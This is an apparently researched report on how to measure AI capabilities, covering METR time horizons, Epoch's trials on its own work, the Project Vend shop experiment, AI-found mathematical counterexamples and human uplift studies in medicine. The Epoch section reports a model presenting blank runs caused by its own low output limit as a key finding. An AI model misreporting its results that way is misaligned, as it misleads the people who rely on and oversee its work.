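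A model with a two-hour horizon can do many two-hour tasks nearly every time and many others hardly ever, rather than having an even chance on each. This helps users, because a few trials on one kind of work should show which group it belongs to. It also means that rerunning a failed task will often produce another failure.

The phrase "80% success" also has two meanings. It can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a task picked at random. The second standard is stricter because a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten for this reason.

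A hospital or an accountancy firm would want to know the 99% horizon, which METR does not publish. A model that succeeded 99% of the time on 228 tasks would fail about two of them, so a couple of faulty tasks could decide the result. Extrapolating from the 50% horizon is no substitute, because the estimate depends on how failure is assumed to vary with task length. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, while a logistic curve with the older slope implies eight minutes.

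### Criticisms of the measure

The most common complaint is that the tasks are too narrow. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people posting the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Ord's essay lists some ways the tasks are narrow: a program can score all of them, they involve no other agents, and they put little limit on resources.

METR concedes most of this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work and says horizons are likely to vary greatly between fields. It adds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when scoring covers the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check. METR has also estimated horizons for other fields from public benchmarks, but it excluded any benchmark where human working time barely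 predicted success. The exclusion was sensible because a horizon would be meaningless there, but it leaves anyone judging an AI system without a figure for those fields. The open-ended tasks METR added in November are a better reply because they test messier work directly.

The human completion times are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in those times. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the times were all off in the same direction by as much as engineers usually differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out of the trend. But the trend could also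 be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, which the public data can't rule out.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's own choices also affect the measured horizons. METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, lowering some by up to 20%.

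*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite complaint, that a fixed 50% standard may be unfair to models because people fail at long tasks too. It proposes using the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than people, a figure that has doubled every 1.9 months. Comparing models with people is right, since an employer compares a system with staff who also make mistakes. But the human curve it uses probably makes people look less reliable than they are at work, because a contractor can give up on a stranger's task that an employee would have to finish.

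The harshest criticism, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For the best model as of 1 September, Naam's extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

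The ratio of 133 is too high because METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success. The 80% horizon must be shorter, and at the older slope it would be about five and a half hours, which is still some 27 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from real requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests are impossible, a system has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a gap this large is strong evidence against using the benchmark horizon to plan ordinary office work.

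### When longer work is not harder

The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI only among tasks of a similar kind. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of those that take people less than 45 minutes, about 17% of those that take 90 to 135 minutes, and none of the 17 longest, which take up to six hours. In the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, longer freelance projects were no harder for AI.

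The scoring explains part of the difference. A task in OSWorld 2.0 counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so a longer task gives it more chances to fail. Freelance projects vary more in kind. An agent that can't judge moving pictures will fail both a two-hour animation and a 40-hour one, but it may do well on a long coding job. The agents in the original freelance study also completed at most 2.5% of the projects, so their success rate could not drop much as projects got longer. A firm that plans to rely on a time horizon should check that success declines with length in its own work. If it doesn't, the type of job is a better guide to whether an agent will succeed.

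### Epoch's tests on its own work

A job involves many kinds of task, and colleagues may never have written down the standards for them. Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task he gave it. Epoch then expanded the trial to 11 tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The systems have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch grades the results with the rubric it would use for an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the AI.

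*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results for six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. If a person had submitted any of the work behind that average, it would have been sent back for revision or rejected.

A system that scores 65% may be less than two-thirds of the way to automation, because the remaining third may be much harder. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and a system has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. It would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. If acceptable work must meet every item, the system would need a 97% chance on each to produce it half the time. Real rubric items are not independent, so the true odds are better, but the leading systems still have further to go than their average scores suggest.

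The worst failures came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. This was more harmful than a crash, because a colleague would have noticed a crash, while a reader of Astra's write-up could have believed the false finding.

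Fable 5.1 had trouble with taste. When Epoch gave it many examples of the house style and asked for a graphic, it crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple one. In research planning, the models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In general, they did well when the request specified the result, as in coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer a standard from examples or decide what mattered.

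Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step of one task and has dropped it from the test. Dropping the step is reasonable for a test of the remaining work, but it lowers the average score. If Epoch removes each task that AI masters, the score could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work.

Newer models did not change the result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. The two models in the title failed even though they rank highest on Epoch's own index of general capability. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and another employer might accept a cluttered chart, but the method is easy to copy.

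### An AI runs a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the best-documented early trial of an AI running a business. For about a month, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, emailed suppliers and dealt with customers over office chat, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

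Claude was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. When staff started asking for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, it stocked up and sold them below cost. It also invented an account for customers to pay into. Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave Anthropic employees 25% off although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claude said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

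None of these decisions is hard. Claude would have correctly answered anyone who asked whether a shop should sell below cost, so a test of business knowledge would have missed the problem. But the shop ran for weeks, losses from its mistakes carried over, and its customers enjoyed looking for weaknesses. The decisions in Vending-Bench, the simulated version of the trial, are also simple, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

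Later in 2025, Anthropic repeated the trial with newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Adding a second agent as chief executive was not much help. Requiring the shopkeeper to look up actual prices and delivery dates before quoting them worked better. Both trials used models that are now far out of date, so they can't show how well a late-2026 system would run a shop.

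## Judging whether a system produces new insight

A system could run a shop at a profit, pass every exam and finish every freelance project without having a new idea. In 2025 many people thought, with good reason, that language models had not gone beyond this kind of work.

### The debate in 2025

Cole Wyeth claimed in a 2025 post that language models had never done anything important. Wyeth wrote that they had memorised more than any person could, but had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski thought this might be wrong, quoted the claim and asked readers for counterexamples.

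Dwarkesh Patel similarly asked why models that know so many facts had made no discoveries by connecting them. He argued that a person of moderate intelligence who knew as much would notice, for instance, that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) relayed Patel's report that nobody had given him a good answer.

Demski's readers suggested examples, but most had a weakness. Google's "co-scientist" proposed five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria, and one matched a result that a research team had not yet published. But the team had apparently published a related finding and given it to the system, and making five guesses raised the odds that one would be right. Another Google system, FunSearch, found a solution to a combinatorics problem that was larger than any previously known, after a language model wrote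 millions of programs, only a few of which worked.

One participant in the discussion proposed a better test: whether anyone can get a model to produce and recognise insights by itself, at least as often as human scientists do. A single success proves little because it could be luck. The model must also recognise its own insights, because if it offers ten solutions and a scientist picks out the right one, the scientist has done some of the work.

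RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) also required that an insight, once explained, make a person say "I get it now" and help them have further ideas. Its author had found no such insights from language models.

### The unit distance problem

Wyeth's claim is now out of date. The first clear counterexample came in May 2026 and concerned a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

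Erdős did better by choosing a different distance. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each of these sums gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes one unit gives a large grid about 8n unit pairs instead of 2n. Numbers with more of the right prime factors give more directions. OpenAI (2026) gives the resulting count as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

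An internal OpenAI model disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs, where δ is a number above zero that does not shrink as n grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid corresponds to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is √−1. He kept this number system and used more and more primes. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model instead fixed the primes and used a sequence of ever larger number systems. Each system forms a grid in many dimensions, and a huge number of the grid's steps still have length 1 when the proof projects it onto the plane.

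Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build such sequences, but using them for this problem was new and far from obvious. Sawin points out that the natural first attempt, swapping in one larger number system, only gives Erdős's old count again, so there is no reason to expect that a whole sequence would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of using growing systems, but considered them too "scary" to work with.

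Tim Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, suggests measuring how big a leap such a proof requires by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since experts without hints could try all 2^k possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, though a valuable one when nearly everyone believes the conjecture. Gowers guesses that this proof needs a fairly short set of hints, and that the human proof of a closely related conjecture would have needed a much longer one.

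Melanie Matchett Wood similarly thinks that the right experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had assembled them and asked for one, but nobody had a reason to. Both judgements make the model's idea seem less impressive, but it still counts as an insight, because people had missed it for 80 years and Gowers would have recommended the paper to a top journal without hesitation.

### The Jacobian conjecture

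The next result, which is easier to check but harder to explain, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn three numbers into three others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points that are very close together cannot land in the same place. The Jacobian conjecture, proposed in 1939, held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points can land in the same place, however far apart they are.

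In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that came from work by the company's model Claude Fable:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is easy to check, since setting x and y to zero gives (z, 0, 0). The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it is still open in two.

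*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains why a blind search would have been very unlikely to find this map. The determinant is constant only if 1,329 coefficients vanish, but each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

Mathematicians worked out afterwards why it works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, A × B × C, so three different pairs multiply to give it: A and BC, B and AC, and C and AB. These pairs are far enough apart that small changes to one never turn it into another. The last step is to find a slice of the space of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify that such a slice exists but has no completely satisfying geometric reason for it.

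Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, felt that the original announcement lacked this kind of explanation. He told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that anyone can check that the map is correct, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

### The 3-SAT problem

In October an AI result overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that many computer scientists had built on. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT problems. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays away", and the task is to find out whether any guest list satisfies them all. With n guests there are 2^n possible lists. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

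OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a method that takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. An exponent of √n, for example, would reduce 2^10,000 steps to 2^100 for 10,000 guests, which is still far too many to carry out. The result matters more for theory than for practice. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

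Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the proof was machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler versions within days. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Systems from two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month, which suggests that the ability is not a fluke of one model.

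### Five checks

These results are unusually clear. For most claimed insights, a judge has to ask five questions:

1. **Is it correct?** A calculation, a proof checker or an experiment should decide this, whatever the explanation sounds like.
2. **Is it new?** Specialists should search the literature, including for the same idea under another name.
3. **Is it important?** The best evidence is that people have changed their beliefs or plans because of it.
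4. **Whose idea was it?** The answer depends on who chose the problem, what they told the system and who picked out the good answer.
5. **How many ideas failed?** The judge needs a count of all the attempts, including those that nobody published.

Correctness is the easiest of these to judge in mathematics. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed Fable's map in a proof assistant the day after the map appeared. Wood warns that without such a check, it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians are not ready for this.

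Novelty is harder to establish than it used to be. Wood notes that when human authors don't cite a closely related paper, colleagues assume they hadn't read it. A language model has in some sense read everything, so colleagues can't assume the same of it. The model's unit distance paper didn't cite several earlier, similar ideas, and nobody can be sure which of them it drew on. New combinations of old ideas should still count as new insight, because human insights are often such combinations.

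Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main list of Erdős's problems, judges a proof's importance by whether it teaches people something about the problem. His answer for the unit distance result is a qualified yes, because it shows that number theory has much more to offer geometry than people suspected. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports a common reservation that proving Erdős right would probably have needed deeper new ideas. Still, other mathematicians took notice quickly. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), a paper from the same month about another well-known conjecture, cites the *Remarks*.

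A result can also be important before anyone understands it. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code, which independent mathematicians verified with several checking programs. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", and it ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

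Most of this proof would not yet count as an insight under RAND's test, because nobody can read it and say "I get it now". The proof still meets the definition used here, because it is new, correct and important enough to change what people believe. Mathematicians can now rely on the many published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. RAND's stricter test is also useful for someone who wants ideas to build on.

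### Whose idea it was

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

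There are at least three possible explanations. One is that the model was trained on the team's conversations. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). Another is that people at Anthropic steered the search more than the announcement suggested, which Mestre thought more likely than deliberate copying. A third is that two groups looking through similar data found the same thing, as scientists often do.

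Outsiders could choose between these explanations if they had every prompt, the agents' full logs and a dated record of the training data. Without this material, a judge can credit the system with finding the enzymes but not with the idea of looking for them. The discovery has not passed the test of importance either, because as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do.

The Navier–Stokes proof of September led to a similar dispute. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Such disputes will probably become more common because scientists increasingly develop ideas by typing them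 into products owned by companies that later announce discoveries.

In other cases, the people involved have described the division of work. OpenAI gave its model a collection of Erdős problems, and Gowers says no human intervened after that in the unit distance disproof. Alpöge did much more for the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says he began with a simpler version of the problem and steered the work towards a version where he hoped to combine two ideas. Alpöge says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. He seems to deserve most of the credit for the strategy, although he might never have finished without Claude.

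People posed all of these problems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg in July that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that what they ask is boring, obviously true or obviously false. He pointed out that mathematicians name great problems after the people who posed them. A system that cannot find good questions would still depend on people for direction, even if it could answer any question they gave it.

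An August result from Anthropic is a partial exception. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of these points lie on the line, up from the previous 41.6%. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that this was evidence of AI doing research instead of just solving the problems people give it.

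### How many ideas failed

Before that success, Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work, then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other agents on further attempts. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these numbers, because most announcements leave such figures out. Wood likewise complains that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from them. A developer can run a model on a long list of problems and announce only the ones it solved. Daniel Litt, who co-wrote the *Remarks*, contrasts working through a list with the approach of human mathematicians, who choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. Working through a list is a good way to make discoveries,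 but a judge who sees only the successes cannot estimate how often the model succeeds.

The number of failures matters most when checking takes effort. Suppose a system produces 1,000 ideas and 2% of them are good. A checker recognises 90% of the good ideas but wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones:

- good ideas that pass: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- bad ideas that pass: 980 × 0.05 = 49

Of the 67 ideas that pass, 18 are good, or about 27%. If a laboratory needs a month to test each one, it will spend 67 months to get 18 results. The laboratory could ask for a system with better ideas or for a better checker:

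| Good ideas among the 1,000 | Bad ideas wrongly passed | Ideas that pass | Good ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 67 | 18 (27%) |
| 4% | 5% | 84 | 36 (43%) |
| 2% | 1% | about 28 | 18 (65%) |
| 2% | None | 18 | 18 (100%) |

Doubling the share of good ideas produces more discoveries, but nearly six in ten of the ideas that pass are still bad. With a perfect checker, the system's failures waste only computing time. Mathematics is close to this last row when a proof assistant checks the ideas, so 650 wrong ideas about the Riemann hypothesis did little harm, but testing that many in medicine could use up several years of a laboratory's budget.

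Scientists also have bad ideas, and they seldom publish how many. A fair comparison with them would need records of the ideas they abandoned as well as their papers. Until somebody collects that data, nobody can say precisely whether a system meets the standard of producing insights as often as a scientist does.

### Which fields have sped up

Another approach is to measure whether a whole field is making discoveries faster, without looking at individual claims. METR's August 2026 study *How much has discovery accelerated?* collected public records from many fields and looked for a change around the start of that year.

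| Field | Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in all of 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security | Flaws disclosed in the Firefox browser | 210 in all of 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers posted online | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Optimisation | Seven records, such as the strength of a chess program | – | No clear change in pace |

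The discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply. AI found at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, although it is recorded as finding only 11% of those in Firefox. The increase was smaller for serious flaws, and the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly than the number found. The gain therefore looks smaller when flaws are judged by importance than when they are simply counted.

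METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it, because the number of papers can double without the number of discoveries doubling. It found three problems on established lists of open problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, but called this weak evidence.

Two of METR's series are now out of date. In August, METR counted one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as solved. The count is now three, because Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis have since been solved, both with contributions from AI.

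The other series follows the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. METR recorded no acceleration, because improvements after 2010 had lowered the exponent by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.371339. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (November 2026) that an OpenAI system has since proved that the exponent is exactly 2.25. That is a drop of about 0.121, roughly 50 times the total drop over the previous 16 years. The proof also shows that no method can do better, so the series ends there.

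One dramatic result does not show that optimisation in general has sped up, and METR's other six series may be as flat as before. But the correction shows that a flat line guarantees little. METR also warned that its data covers only public discoveries. OpenAI and other companies may have secretly found faster ways to train AI.

### Why cheap checking came first

When a program can check answers quickly, developers can use it to mark millions of attempts during training and, afterwards, to discard the model's bad ideas before anyone reads them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found evidence of faster progress on three of its four measures of ability, but those three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

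Easy checking seems to allow fast progress without guaranteeing it. Optimisation is also easy to check, since a computer can time a program or play a chess engine against its predecessor, yet METR found no clear acceleration there. METR suggests that differences in AI spending between fields may account for part of the gap, along with secrecy and poor data. Companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws, for example.

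AI also has advantages unrelated to checking. Bloom says that to find the unit distance counterexample, a person would have needed a lot of time, a willingness to assume Erdős was wrong, faith in an unpromising method and a good knowledge of a distant field. Few people have all four, but a model is trained on text about every field and can try an unpromising method without risking a year of work. This should help it in biology as well as in mathematics.

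### Where checking is slow

Research ideas are hard to judge until someone has carried them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had specialists in language processing compare ideas from experts with ideas from an AI system, without knowing which were which. The specialists rated the AI's ideas as more novel, though perhaps slightly less feasible. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the system generated on a topic were distinct.

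In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 experts each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Reviewers then scored the resulting papers. Scores for the AI's ideas fell further than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared. Judging ideas by their proposals had let too many weak ones through. The models in both studies are now old, so the studies are more useful as a guide to testing ideas than as a measure of how well today's systems generate them.

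More recent evidence on research taste, the ability to choose what is worth trying, is much more favourable. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, but a separate coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the outcome. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

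This is strong evidence that a model can choose good experiments once it has a problem. It doesn't show that the model can choose a good problem, which was Buzzard's complaint. Models failed to design useful tests for METR, which suggests that they often can't choose good problems. Both results can be true because an experiment in AI research gives a result within hours or days, while it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

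OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that, in early laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five targets tested. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). That rate is useful when a laboratory can test many proteins at once. But attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine, and the later steps take years and often fail.

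Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Scientists with a growing backlog have little use for a system that generates more ideas unless it can also pick out the few good ones.

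## Measuring whether people do better with the system's help

Most tests so far give a system a well-prepared problem and have someone qualified judge the answer. People who need advice often can't prepare the problem well or judge the answer themselves. Suppose a tenant who wants to leave her flat before the lease ends asks a chatbot that can answer most questions about housing law correctly. She may ask how to word her notice, even though the lease doesn't allow her to give any. She may leave out the renewal she signed in March because she doesn't know it matters. She may get a correct warning that she will owe three months' rent, but prefer to believe a friend who says landlords never collect. Or the answer may describe a right to leave early that doesn't exist in her country, and she may believe it. An exam in housing law would detect only the last of these problems.

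### Three results from one trial

To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to work with the AI or without it, and also run the AI alone on the same problems. Suppose people alone solve 50% of the problems, the AI alone solves 90%, and people with the AI solve 60%. The uplift is 10 percentage points. The AI could have solved another 30% of the problems, but its users did not benefit from that ability.

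People in the comparison group should have whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine or a textbook, because that is what the AI would replace. The researchers should also measure what people achieve, since people can be wrong about how much a tool helps them.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends randomised comparisons as one way for AI companies to track how much AI speeds up different kinds of research, but notes that they take much more effort than staff surveys. Much of the available evidence therefore comes from surveys.

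### When to follow the advice

Even an excellent adviser can make some people worse off. Suppose an adviser is right 85% of the time. A beginner who is right 60% of the time gains 25 percentage points in accuracy by always following the advice, but an expert who is right 90% of the time loses five.

The expert can gain too if the adviser signals when it is unsure. Say it is sure on 80% of questions and right on 95% of those, and unsure on the other 20% and right on 45% of those. Its overall accuracy is still 85%:

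0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85

If each person follows the adviser when it is sure and otherwise relies on their own judgement, both do better than the adviser alone:

| | Alone | Always follows the adviser | Follows it only when it is sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 60% | 85% | 88% |
| Expert | 90% | 85% | 94% |

The table assumes that people do equally well on the questions the adviser is sure about and on the others. If the expert is right on 95% of the first kind and 70% of the second, she still averages 90% alone, but following the adviser's confident answers doesn't raise her score above 90%. The adviser helps her most when it is good at the questions she finds hard.

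A signal like this could have been useful to the management consultants in the field experiment that Gans cites, since AI helped them on some tasks and hurt them on others.

### Medicine

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that a coordinating program runs a simulated panel of medical experts. The system chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its ideas as the results come in.

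EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These are large gaps, but Microsoft compared its system only with individual physicians, and a hospital would normally send such unusual patients to specialists. The scores also compare the AI alone with physicians alone, so they don't show how well a physician would do with MAI-DxO or whether patients would recover sooner. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which real patients will talk to the system. That will be a harder test, because a patient may not mention the important symptom.

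In an earlier trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

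The chatbots alone did very well at naming a relevant condition, but people using the same chatbots did not:

| | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbots in conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participants' final answers | Below 34.5% |

The first drop, of about 26 points, happened during the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot might suggest.

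The second drop, of at least 34 points, happened because participants often left the chatbot's correct suggestion out of their answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Participants hardly improved on this when choosing among them, since 39% of the conditions in their answers were right. One participant trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident".

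The chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, so the uplift on that task was negative, even though the chatbots alone were right about twice as often as the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if the chatbot users had scored 34.5%, the control group would have scored about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

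The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, so these figures are out of date, but the problem with testing remains. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while its users scored below 20% on that scenario. Replacing the participants with simulated patients didn't solve this, because the simulated patients did better than real people and their results only weakly predicted real people's results. To find out how people will do with a new model, a developer has to test it with people.

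*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of LLMs start after the hardest part of the job, which is turning a patient's account into a clear case. In a classic study it cites, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before answering and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

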